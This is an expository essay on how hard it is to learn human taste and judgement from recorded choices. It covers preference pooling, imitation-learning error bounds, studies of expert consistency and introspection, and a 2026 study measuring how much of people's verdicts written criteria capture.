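*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives exact conditions that determine which wrong models of behaviour are tolerable. It concludes that nobody can realistically eliminate partial identifiability or misspecification, except perhaps in very narrow domains. Armstrong and Mindermann would accept that assumptions help, but they argue that the assumptions can't come from observing behaviour alone. They add that since people often agree about when someone is being irrational, people must already share some of these assumptions.

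With taste, there is less to base the assumptions on. In chess, almost everyone is trying to win, and the rules define winning, so it is safe to call a lost queen a mistake. When an editor rejects a story that other editors would have taken, no result shows whether she made a mistake or wanted something else.

### When many people judge

Developers usually pool choices from many people, and the data rarely include everything that affected each choice. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call the missing information "hidden context", which can include who the judge was, what standard she applied or whether she was tired. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about a grant for poor students, so training on their choices teaches the chatbot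 to mention the grant less. The change is slightly better for most users but much worse for the few who need the money.

Suppose 60% of people gain 1 from getting X instead of Y, and the other 40% lose 5. On average,

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4

so Y is better by 1.4. But if everyone picks what suits them, 60% of the choices go to X, and the Bradley-Terry score of X comes out higher by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(1.5), or about 0.41. The fit is perfect and the ranking is the reverse of the average.

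Now suppose the 40% lose only 0.5. X is then better by 0.4 on average, but people make exactly the same choices as before. So no method can determine from these choices alone which option is better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which holds even with unlimited comparisons.

The example assumes that nobody ever picks the option that is worse for them. If each person instead chose noisily, following their own Bradley-Terry model, those who gain 1 would pick X 73% of the time and those who lose 5 would almost never pick it. X would then get only 44% of the choices, and the fitted scores would favour Y by about 0.24. This ranks the options correctly but greatly understates the true gap of 1.4. The size of the problem therefore depends on whether people with a lot at stake choose more consistently than people with little, which is a fact about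 behaviour that can't be derived from the theorem.

With more than two items, Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Bradley-Terry fitting ranks them by "Borda count", a voting rule that scores each item by how often it beats the others on average. Their theorem assumes unlimited data, every pair compared equally often, and a model free to give each item any score. Borda count can rank one draft above another that most raters prefer. Say 60% of raters prefer draft X to Y and Y to Z, while 40% prefer Y to Z and Z to X. X wins 60% of its comparisons overall, while Y wins 40% of those against X and all of those against Z, an average of 70%. Y therefore comes first, but only because the comparisons include Z, which every rater thinks is worse than Y. So the ranking that a reward model learns depends partly on which other drafts the developers included. Borda count also gives raters a reason to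 lie. If the 60% claimed to prefer Z to Y, Y's average would fall to 40% and X would win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show when pooling is harmless. If the differences between people are equally large and equally random for every item, and their distribution meets a mild condition on its shape, the fitted scores rank items as the average does. Tired raters may well come close to differing equally on every item, but raters from different camps don't, because a few divisive items account for most of their disagreement.

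Their partial remedy is a reward model that outputs a spread of possible scores for each item instead of a single number. They tested it on a public set of conversations in which raters had judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, without labeling which was which. One version of the model attributed 89% of the variation in scores to the text itself when trained on the helpfulness half, 77% when trained on the harmlessness half, and 53% when trained on both. The lower figure for the combined data indicated that something was missing from it. The spread also helped against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of the jailbreaks. Another version of the new model, which used a score near the bottom of each answer's spread, did so for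 13%, and was only two percentage points worse at judging helpfulness.

The theorem still applies, since the model has to assume something about the shape of the spread. The average also isn't obviously the right target. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that using it could favour whoever has the most extreme preferences. That seems a real danger for literary taste, because a reader who hates a book intensely isn't necessarily a better judge of it.

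### Copying a performance step by step

Behaviour cloning, the plain imitation of demonstrations, avoids the problem of inferring a reward. It is difficult because a skilled performance has many steps, and each step changes the situation for the next. A learner driver who drifts towards the kerb needs to know how to steer away from it, but the expert never drifted and so never showed her how.

Suppose a task has T steps, that a mistake costs at most 1 at each step, and that the learner disagrees with the expert a fraction ε of the time in situations the expert visited. The chance that the learner leaves the expert's path at some point is then at most Tε. In the worst case it never finds its way back and goes wrong at every remaining step, which costs at most T. So

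expected extra cost ≤ Tε × T = T²ε

With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the bound is 0.001 × 100², or 10. Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell proved this bound, and on some tasks the loss does grow with the square of the number of steps.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The learner first copies some demonstrations. It then tries the task itself, while the expert records what she would have done in each situation the learner reached. The training program adds these answers to the data, retrains the learner on everything, and repeats the process. Here ε is the learner's error rate in situations it reaches on its own.

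To bound the cost, imagine that the learner performs the first part of the task and the expert finishes it. Handing over one step later adds just one decision by the learner. That decision differs from the expert's with probability ε, and if it does, it costs at most some amount u, because the expert takes over straight away. Going from a run done entirely by the expert to one done entirely by the learner takes T such changes, so

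expected extra cost ≤ uTε

When u is 1, this bound is 0.1, a hundredth of the earlier one. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., and it did better than plain copying in both.

The comparison overstates DAgger's advantage in two ways. An error rate of 0.001 is harder to reach on the learner's own attempts, which include situations no expert would get into. Also, u is small only if the expert can recover from a mistake. If a sculptor's apprentice knocks the nose off a statue, the master can't put it back. In the worst case, u is as large as T and the advantage disappears. A writer is in a better position because she can delete a bad sentence. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies the method to language models that carry out long tasks, with a teacher supplying the right action in situations the model itself has reached.

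*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that plain copying works better on long tasks than most researchers had for years inferred from the T² bound. The paper analyses a learner trained with the logarithmic penalty that language models use when learning to predict the next word. If the learner uses the same parameters at every step, longer demonstrations also contain more evidence about them. The chance of a mistake anywhere in a run then falls as the number of demonstrations rises, and doesn't grow with the length of the task. The loss in reward therefore grows only in proportion to T, or not at all if the total reward is capped, as it is when a proof is simply right or wrong. The paper also proves that correction by the expert can't improve on this in general.

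The theorem holds only if the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly. The results are weaker for experts who don't always do the same thing in the same situation, which includes most writers. If rewards add up over the steps, the number of demonstrations needed to copy such an expert can again grow with the square of T.

In practice, correction often does beat copying, and two later papers offer different explanations. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied learners that can't represent the expert exactly, and whose errors therefore build up with length again. The data contain enough information to avoid this, but they proved that it happens with any training method that adds up a penalty for each step, including methods that use correction. They also proved, under a standard assumption from cryptography,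 that no efficient algorithm can avoid it entirely, even for a simple class of models. Systems learning tacit skills are likely to have this problem. If a carpenter responds to the feel of the wood but the recording contains only video, no policy based on the video can match hers exactly.

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, suppose instead that the expert sometimes slips and that the learner should match her without the slips. If she slips at one step in ten, only about one recording in 38,000 gets through 100 steps without a slip. They proved that the number of recordings needed grows exponentially with the number of steps, and that no method of learning from recordings alone can do much better. If the learner can ask the same unreliable expert what to do at each step of its own attempts, the number of rounds needed grows at most with the square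 of the number of steps, because most of her answers are right and her slips no longer spoil the rest of the run. In the basic version, the learner knows how often the expert slips and in what way. They also tested this on sums and school mathematics problems with a deliberately unreliable teacher, and learning from the teacher's answers to the model's own attempts worked much better than copying.

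This doesn't contradict Foster and colleagues, who ask the learner to match the expert's recorded behavior, including mistakes. Which theorem is right for an editor depends on whether the model should reproduce the mistakes she made when tired.

Physical movements are even harder to imitate than words because they can be slightly off. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that a learner's errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if small disturbances die out by themselves and the expert is perfectly steady. Their construction uses two machines that look the same in the demonstrations, but the correction that steadies one unsettles the other. The theorem covers learners whose movements are a smooth function of what they currently observe, with at most a fixed amount of random noise. In their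 simulations, learners that committed to several movements at a time largely avoided the problem. It can also be avoided if the demonstrations cover enough nearby situations and the expert steadies the machine. But if the machine is unstable by itself, no method of learning from ordinary demonstrations alone works in every case.

Many robot systems round each movement to one of a fixed list, which makes movements more like words. According to *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026), the rounding error adds to the error from having too few demonstrations, and in general both accumulate over the steps of a task. Even infinitely many demonstrations would not reduce the rounding error. When a robot fails, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, advises engineers to check whether the demonstrations covered the situations the robot met, since a low error rate on the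 demonstrations doesn't guarantee success.

### What more data cures

More data of the same kind reduces chance error but does not show how strongly raters prefer their choices. In the case where 60% choose X and 40% choose Y, a sample of 100 raters gives a score difference of 0.41 with a standard error of about 0.2, and 10,000 raters reduce the standard error to 0.02. Even then, the developers cannot tell whether the average preference favours X by 0.4 or Y by 1.4. They would learn more by asking a few hundred of the raters how strongly they preferred their choice.

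Likewise, fifty of the editor's verdicts at a new magazine would reveal more about her taste than another thousand at her old one. If a model is going to write stories, she would probably help it more by correcting its drafts than by supplying more of her own finished stories. But no further record of her choices can show whether she dislikes stories with dead narrators or keeps misjudging them. Asking her would help only if she knows her own reasons.

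## Experiments on human experts: how consistent their judgement is and how well they explain it

An editor can pass on her taste only if it stays consistent from one reading to the next. If she can also explain it accurately, she can write much of it down, so others don't need to infer it from her choices. Psychologists, and more recently the organisers of scientific conferences, have tested experts on both points.

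### Judging the same thing twice

The simplest test of consistency is to give a judge the same item again without telling her. *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) describes four years of such tests, with 65 to 70 judges a year. Each panel of four judges tasted 30 wines, including three glasses from the same bottle. About one judge in ten kept all three within a single medal group. Another one in ten sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold. Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked.

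Since the judge and the bottle stayed the same, these differences are nearly all noise. Some of that noise may come from the format, since tasting thirty wines at a sitting must tire anyone's palate. A follow-up, *How Expert are “Expert” Wine Judges?* (Hodgson, 2009), measured agreement with weighted kappa, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Hodgson suggested 0.7 as the minimum for an expert, and fewer than 30% of the judges in two studies reached it. Although the threshold is his own choice, a model trained on single scores from such judges would learn from very noisy data.

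Two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, tested whether different experts agree. In 2014 the organisers sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). The 2021 organisers repeated this with five times as many papers (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*).

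| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Accepted by neither | 101 | 580 |
| Splits expected if committees chose at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Acceptances that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |

With different reviewers, about half of the accepted papers would have been different. Some of this disagreement is unavoidable because many papers are close to the acceptance threshold. When Beygelzimer and colleagues disregarded splits that the committees' notes marked as borderline, the share of papers on which the committees disagreed fell from 23.0% to 16.0%. However, the 580 papers that neither committee accepted include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Excluding those raises the disagreement rate from 23.0% to 26.6%.

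Committees agreed least about which papers were best. In 2021 one set of committees chose 29 papers for talks or other special attention and the other set chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

Cortes and Lawrence also divided each reviewer's score into three parts: the quality that all reviewers see in the paper (variance 1.28), the reviewer's general harshness or generosity (0.24), and whatever remains (1.27). With harshness removed, about half of the variation in scores is specific to the individual reviewer. That half mixes personal liking with noise, and the two can't be separated here because each reviewer judged a paper only once.

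Even this may be too generous. If three reviewers' individual views are independent, averaging them should cancel much of the disagreement, and the two committees' average scores should correlate at

1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3) ≈ 0.75

The actual correlation was 0.55, which implies that only about 29% of the variation in a single reviewer's scores is shared. One possible reason is that reviewers on the same committee see one another's scores and move towards them, and this appears in the model as agreement about quality.

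*The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026), which tries to estimate disagreement from ordinary reviews, warns of the same problem. Huang used 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR, another machine learning conference, from 2017 to 2025. He estimated how much of the scores came from the paper and how much from the reviewer, then simulated two committees for each paper. The committees disagreed on 20 to 25% of papers, with no clear trend over the years. When checked against the 2021 experiment, the method gave a disagreement rate of 21.9%, somewhat below the real 26.6%. Huang calls the main figures exploratory.

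In 2021 the two committees' average scores correlated at 0.586, so reviewers share some judgement that a model could learn. A model that had learned exactly what reviewers share, and none of their quirks, would correlate with a committee's scores at the square root of 0.586, or about 0.77, which is higher than the correlation between the two committees. A model trained on many experts could therefore agree with them more closely than they agree with one another.

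But a shared standard needn't be a good one. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both judged papers by counting references. As a rough check on quality, they looked up citations seven years later. Among 414 accepted papers, review scores did not correlate significantly with citations (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace to a later publication, those with higher scores tended to have more citations. They conclude that reviewers, much like the wine judges, were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. That conclusion goes a little too far, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation. Citations also measure attention as much as merit.

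### Judges who can see one another

Citations and sales depend partly on earlier citations and sales. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts measured this effect with 14,341 visitors, mostly teenagers, to a website known as the Music Lab. Visitors could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest were divided among eight separate "worlds" and also saw how often earlier visitors in their own world had downloaded each song. The download counts in each world started at zero.

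In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than among people choosing independently. A song's share of downloads also differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed songs in order of popularity instead of placing them randomly in a grid. The best songs, those that independent listeners downloaded most, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did very well, but almost any other result was possible. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, the experimenters reversed the popularity figures that participants saw. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

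The participants were teenagers choosing free songs, not experts, but the finding matters for anyone who trains a model on recorded judgements. In the real world we see only one history. An observer in any one of the eight worlds would have seen a clear consensus about which songs were good, and counting more downloads would only have made it look firmer. Collecting choices from people who can't see what others chose solves this problem.

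### When an intuition deserves trust

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) is a joint paper by Daniel Kahneman, who spent much of his career showing that expert intuition fails, and Gary Klein, who spent much of his admiring it. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They conclude that an intuition deserves trust only if the situation contains cues that indicate what will happen and the expert has had enough practice and feedback to learn them. The expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition deserves trust.

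Klein and his colleagues found that fire commanders choosing a plan usually thought of only one, ran through it in their heads, and changed it if they saw a problem. The researchers had expected them to compare two options. Fire commanders meet both conditions, because burning buildings give signs before they collapse and a commander sees many fires. Experts who forecast politics years ahead have no such signs to learn from, and in Philip Tetlock's long study they did no better than people who read newspapers.

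Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. His hunches kept coming true because he checked them by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, which spread the disease.

A magazine editor hears from readers about the stories she printed but almost never finds out what they would have thought of the ones she rejected. If the stories on her cover sell well, that may be because she put them on the cover. By Kahneman and Klein's standard, she has probably learned which of the stories she prints will please her own readers, but she has had much less feedback to correct her sense of what to reject.

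### The reasons people give

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but gave reasons such as the quality of the knit. None mentioned position, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly all denied that it had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people asked for their reasons often give a plausible theory of why someone would choose as they did.

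In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces. They sometimes secretly handed people the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Many did not notice the swap and explained a choice they had not made. These explanations differed very little from the ones people gave for their real choices.

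Philosophers still dispute what the stocking study shows. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the usual sceptical readings misidentify what introspection is supposed to reveal. The study is also an odd guide to expertise, because the stockings were identical and nobody had a good reason to choose one pair, while an editor choosing between two very different stories has many good reasons. Still, the study shows that a sincere explanation of a choice can leave out a strong influence on it.

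Asking people to explain a judgement can change it. In *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 students rated strawberry jams that experts had already rated. Students who first analysed why they felt as they did about each jam agreed less with the experts (an average correlation of about 0.11) than students who simply tasted the jams (about 0.55). In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Students who analysed their reasons and students who evaluated every feature of every course both made choices further from expert opinion than students given neither task. Wilson and Schooler think that analysing reasons draws attention to the wrong criteria, and that rating many features makes the options look more alike.

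Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) argue that people left to themselves often form satisfactory preferences and that explaining them can do harm, though they grant that a preference someone has thought about may be better informed, even if it is further from the experts'. The participants in the jam and course studies were not experts, who presumably have better words for what they taste. Still, filling in a form about plot, style and originality before choosing a story may change which story a rater chooses. When collecting preferences, it therefore seems safer to ask for the choice first and the reasons afterwards.

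### A model of the judge

Psychologists have long had a way to find out what a judge relies on without asking her. It is called policy capturing. The researcher collects many of her past decisions, describes each case by a few measurable cues, and uses regression to find the weights that best reproduce her decisions:

predicted verdict = w₁ × cue₁ + w₂ × cue₂ + … + constant

For an editor, the cues might be a story's length, the number of characters and how soon something happens. A large weight on length means that her verdicts tend to vary with length, whatever she says about it. A reward model also predicts verdicts, but its formula is far more flexible and nobody has to choose the cues in advance.

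In 1970, Lewis Goldberg found that regressions fitted to clinicians' judgements were almost always more accurate than the clinicians themselves, a result that Kahneman and Klein summarise. He asked 29 clinicians to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic from their scores on the 11 scales of a personality test. The cases came from 861 patients whose diagnoses were already known. He fitted a separate regression to each clinician's judgements, then compared the clinician and the regression on new cases.

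It seems odd that a copy should beat its original, but a little algebra explains it. Measure accuracy by correlation with the true diagnosis, and let R be the correlation between a clinician's judgements and her own model's predictions. Then

clinician's accuracy = R × model's accuracy + √(1 − R²) × c

where c is the correlation between the true diagnosis and the part of her judgement that the model leaves out. If that part is pure noise, c is zero. With R at 0.8 and a model accuracy of 0.5, the clinician scores only 0.4. She applies roughly the right weights, but tiredness or the previous case pushes her off them, and the model never has a bad afternoon. To draw level she would need c to be about 0.17, which means that what she adds to the formula would have to be worth something. In Goldberg's data it evidently wasn't worth enough. According to Kahneman and Klein, a large meta-analysis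 by Karelaia and Hogarth (2008) found strong support for the effect in general and for inconsistency as an important part of the explanation.

Goldberg's clinicians saw only 11 numbers, so they had little chance to notice anything the model couldn't, which somewhat weakens his result. But in about 20 studies that Paul Meehl reviewed in 1954, people often had more information than the formula used, and the formula still predicted better in almost every case. Those formulas were fitted to what actually happened to patients or students, whereas a model of the editor has to learn from the editor.

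Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that a formula giving every cue equal weight often beats human judges too, provided each cue counts in the right direction. So a model that predicts outcomes better than an expert may simply be less inconsistent than she is, without having captured anything particular to her. To show that a model has learned one editor's taste, researchers would need to test whether it predicts her verdicts on new stories better than an equal-weights formula or a model of another editor does.

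Such models are worst at rare, decisive cues. Suppose that once in a thousand stories, an editor recognises a submission as a Chekhov story with the names changed. A regression on length, characters and pace can't represent that cue, and even with a variable for plagiarism it would have too few cases to estimate a weight. Omitting the cue hardly affects the model's average accuracy, but printing the story would be a disaster. A plain regression also adds up its cues, so it can't learn that a slow opening is a fault in a thriller but a virtue in a ghost story unless someone adds a term for the interaction between pace and genre.

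### The chick sexers

Hatcheries need to separate male and female chicks within hours of hatching, when they look almost the same. Professionals do it by glancing at a tiny bump, called the bead, inside the vent. The skill has become a standard example of tacit knowledge. Horsey (2002) reports in *The art of chicken sexing* that experts often claim to have no idea how they decide.

For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) visited Heimer Carlson, who had sexed some 55 million chicks over 50 years. They asked him to circle the important area in each of 18 published photographs. Once they knew where to look, they saw that the bead was usually convex in males and flat or concave in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch. They put this on a single illustrated instruction sheet that took about a minute to read.

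Beginners classified 60.5% of the photographs correctly before reading the instruction sheet and 84% afterwards. A second group, who took the test twice without instructions, did slightly worse the second time. Five professionals, with an average of 24 years in the job, scored 72% on the same photographs. After instruction, the beginners also tended to make mistakes on the same photographs as the professionals did. The correlation between the beginners' and professionals' accuracy on each photograph rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

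This result doesn't show that a sheet of instructions can replace a professional. The photographs mostly showed rare and difficult types, and the professionals reported that at their best they were right over 99% of the time on the job. They can also gently squeeze a live chick to make the bead easier to read. The researchers worked out their rule from the same 18 photographs they used in the test, so they didn't show how well it works on new ones. The professionals said they needed only two or three months to reach 95% accuracy but years to reach their best, largely because of unusual types to which the simple rule may not apply.

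Even so, one written instruction conveyed a large part of a skill that people had thought could only come from long practice. None of the professionals remembered seeing a similar diagram in training, where they had sexed live birds while an expert checked the results. Some of them already described males as "round" and females as "pointy", so they could put half of the rule into words. In Collins's terms, much of this knowledge was only relational, and experts who say they can't explain how they do something have sometimes just not been asked in the right way.

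### Asking better questions

Cognitive task analysis is a family of interview methods for finding out what skilled people notice. The interviewer takes the expert back through a particular incident and asks what was going on at each point. She doesn't ask for general reasons, which Nisbett and Wilson give grounds to distrust. From many such accounts, she works out which cues the expert was using.

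Kahneman and Klein describe research with nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns. The nurses could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. In a study published in 1993, Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter questioned the nurses about specific cases and assembled a list of cues. Some cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Researchers confirmed the cues with nurses at another hospital and turned the list into a training course.

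An interviewer could do the same with an editor, going through twenty stories she nearly accepted and asking where in each one she began to lose interest. The resulting list would probably be better than one she wrote on her own, because it would come from actual decisions. But the nurses' cues could be checked against blood tests, and Carlson's rule against the sex of the chick. The editor's list can only be checked against her own verdicts, by giving it to another person or a model and counting how many of her decisions on new stories they predict correctly.

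## Predicting recorded human judgements and measuring what written criteria miss

Testing a list of criteria properly takes more decisions than one editor makes, but whole communities make enough. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected people's existing verdicts on stories, jokes, software, scientific papers and other texts, and measured how well written criteria predict them. They also trained a model directly on the texts and verdicts. If the trained model predicts new verdicts better than the criteria do, it has probably learned something that the criteria leave out. They call this difference in predictive performance the articulability gap.

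### The judgements

The dataset has 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements from seven fields: coding, mathematics, law and policy, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. Only about 16 million of the judgements are separately recorded decisions, reviews or votes. The rest come from totals, such as the number of likes on a news outlet's post.

Some of the judges are gatekeepers who accept or reject every item they receive, such as software maintainers reviewing proposed changes or conferences reviewing papers. Others are experts who pick a few winners from a pool, for a prize, a newspaper's homepage or an annual list of the best very short stories. The rest are crowds, who upvote jokes, cite papers or read articles often enough to put them on a most-read list.

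Spangher and colleagues turned these records into 42 prediction tasks. In one, a model reads stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories from premises that others post, and predicts which ones got more upvotes. The main comparisons use the 28 tasks that had both a criteria-based predictor and a trained model.

They score every predictor by its AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that it gives a random story from the popular group a higher score than a random story from the unpopular group. Guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1, so only the part above 0.5 reflects anything a predictor has learned. Radiologists with a d′ of 1 would have an AUC of about 0.76.

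### Programs, criteria and a trained model

The simplest of the three predictors uses only programs. For a proposed software change, a program can run the project's tests and count how many newly pass or fail. For a story, one program roughly estimates the plot's shape from paragraph breaks and the density of action verbs.

The second predictor adds written criteria. For stories, the strongest criteria included deliberate contrasts of image and tone, a rhythm that works when the story is read aloud, and small tensions that keep the reader interested. A language model with 31 billion parameters read each text and marked every criterion as met, partly met, not met or not applicable. Another model learned from past verdicts how much weight to give each mark. This is much like policy capturing, except that a language model can measure cues such as "subtext" that nobody could have put into a regression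 in 1970.

The third predictor, the full model, is a language model with 8 billion parameters. Spangher and colleagues fine-tuned it on the texts and verdicts, much as developers train a reward model. They trained one version on the text alone and another on the text plus the marks, and used whichever scored better. Choosing the better version slightly inflates the full model's score, though the two versions scored almost the same for story upvotes.

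All three predictors were tested on texts they had not seen in training. Stories written for the same prompt were either all in the training set or all in the test set, so a model couldn't improve its score by memorizing how well stories for a particular prompt had done.

### Looking for criteria, and estimating the ones not found

The comparison is fair only if the list of criteria is good. Spangher and colleagues started from 53,413 criteria that people had written in online rubrics, professional guidance and community rules. They also had language models propose new ones. In one method, they gave a language model texts with their verdicts and had it suggest what separates the winners from the losers. They then gave it the texts whose verdicts the current list predicted wrongly, and had it try again. In another, they trained a network to break texts down into many features, kept the features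 that best predicted the verdicts, and had a language model describe each one in words.

However long the search runs, it may have missed something. To estimate how much, they borrowed a method from ecology called capture-recapture. If a naturalist's last hundred catches were nearly all of species she had caught before, few species are probably left to find. If half were new to her, many are. In the last round of the search on story upvotes, 36.7% of the proposed criteria were new. The criteria found during the search had raised the AUC by 0.015. If the criteria still missing are worth no more in proportion than the ones already found, they could add at most

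0.015 × 0.367 / (1 − 0.367) ≈ 0.009

This assumes that the search tends to find the most valuable criteria first. The search found new criteria in every round, but they soon stopped improving the predictions, which gives the assumption some support.

The estimate did less well when they tested it. They cut seven of their searches short at a total of 30 points and checked whether the later rounds gained more than the estimate allowed. According to the main text, the gains stayed within the estimate all 30 times, but according to the appendix describing the test, they did so only 18 times. Most failures came early, and from the third round onwards the estimate held in 13 of 16 cases.

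Another check gave stronger evidence against the formula's bound. They ran three other published search methods on the same tasks and added the resulting criteria to their own. For story upvotes, this raised the AUC from 0.665 to 0.703, an improvement of 0.038, when the formula's upper bound was 0.009. Adding the other methods' criteria produced improvements above the bound on ten of the thirteen tasks where they could compare the two. So the formula roughly estimates what more rounds of the same search would have found, but not everything that someone could put into words.

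### Cues that have nothing to do with quality

The full model can also get too much credit. If a removal notice is still attached to a joke's text, the model might use it to predict that moderators removed the joke. No critic would list the notice as a criterion, so the accuracy gained from it would appear in the results as taste that nobody can articulate.

Spangher and colleagues therefore looked for spurious cues. One test scrambles the words of each text, which destroys argument, pacing and surprise. If a supposed measure of pacing still separates winners from losers afterwards, it is measuring length or vocabulary. Another test compares only texts of the same length or period, to see whether a cue still predicts anything. In a third, a language model classifies each cue as concerning either the quality of the work or just its circumstances. The researchers deleted some cues from the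 texts, compared texts that shared others, and for the rest subtracted the part of a model's scores that the cues could predict.

To check the procedure, the researchers added a footnote mark to 55% of the popular jokes and 15% of the unpopular ones. They also wrote a criterion that detected the mark but sounded like a point of craft, "typographic closure after the punchline". The procedure flagged this criterion and none of 112 genuine ones.

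Some decisions about which cues count as spurious are debatable. The 70 cues declared spurious for stories include fragmented, staccato paragraphs and the amount of dialogue punctuation. But a reader may like short paragraphs, in which case that preference is part of her taste. The researchers acknowledge that no statistic can settle such cases.

### How much of a story's popularity the criteria capture

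For story upvotes, the programs alone had an AUC of 0.609, the criteria raised it to 0.665, and the full model reached 0.792. The share of the predictable signal that the criteria capture is therefore

(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) = 0.165 / 0.292 ≈ 57%

The paper also reports 57%. Its printed formula divides the full model's score by itself, which would always give 100%. This is evidently a misprint, since using the criteria's score as the numerator gives the paper's figures for stories and academic papers.

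The 57% changes a good deal with the corrections described above:

| Comparison for story upvotes | Criteria | Full model | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
| Adding the other methods' criteria and the allowance for missing ones | 0.712 | 0.792 | 73% |
| Subtracting the 70 spurious cues from the full model | 0.665 | 0.737 | 70% |
| Making both corrections | 0.712 | 0.737 | 89% |

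The last row understates the full model's performance because it subtracts the model's credit for spurious cues but not any credit the criteria got from the same cues. The subtraction also removes some real quality, since longer stories are sometimes better. The true share is probably between 57% and 89%, with no good reason to prefer the lower end.

Timing is a further problem with this task. When a story was posted and how early it came in the thread predict its votes with an AUC of 0.829, better than the full model does. Early stories presumably collect votes because more people see them, much as songs in the Music Lab experiment gained downloads by already having some. The full model isn't given the time of posting, but the text may contain clues to it, perhaps because writers who hurry to be first write differently. When Spangher and colleagues added timing to the list of spurious cues,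 the gap fell from 0.097 to 0.037. When they instead compared stories at similar places in the thread, it stayed between 0.057 and 0.089. Timing therefore explains part of the gap, but not all of it.

Story upvotes are also one of the stronger cases for a gap between the full model and the written criteria, and the evidence is much weaker for some other tasks. The researchers subtracted spurious cues from the full model on thirteen tasks, and on ten of these its score fell to the level of the criteria or below. They consider these ten results uninformative because the subtraction is so severe, and prefer to test whether the full model still improves a prediction that already uses both the criteria and the cues. The improvement was 0.099 for story upvotes. On two tasks about which answer won a reward on a question-and-answer site, it was only 0.013 for mathematics and 0.006 for programming.

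### Fields and judges

Before these corrections, the criteria capture at least 85% of the predictable signal in a typical task in coding, mathematics, journalism or law. In humour, fiction and peer review they capture between 61% and 85%. These tasks give an idea of the range:

| Task | Who judges | Programs | With criteria | Full model | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News homepage placement | experts | 0.643 | 0.729 | 0.740 | 95% |
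| Accepted answer, mathematics site | gatekeeper | 0.591 | 0.632 | 0.644 | 92% |
| Accepted answer, programming site | gatekeeper | 0.639 | 0.733 | 0.764 | 88% |
| Agency replies to a public comment | gatekeeper | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 88% |
| Joke upvotes | crowd | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Conference accepts paper | gatekeeper | not reported | 0.668 | 0.777 | 61% |
| Citations | crowd | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
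| Story upvotes | crowd | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |

The criteria can capture a high share of what the full model can predict even when the judgement is hard to predict. For accepted answers in mathematics, that share is 92%, but the full model does only a little better than guessing. The person who asked the question decides which answer to accept, and much of that decision may depend on things that aren't in the text.

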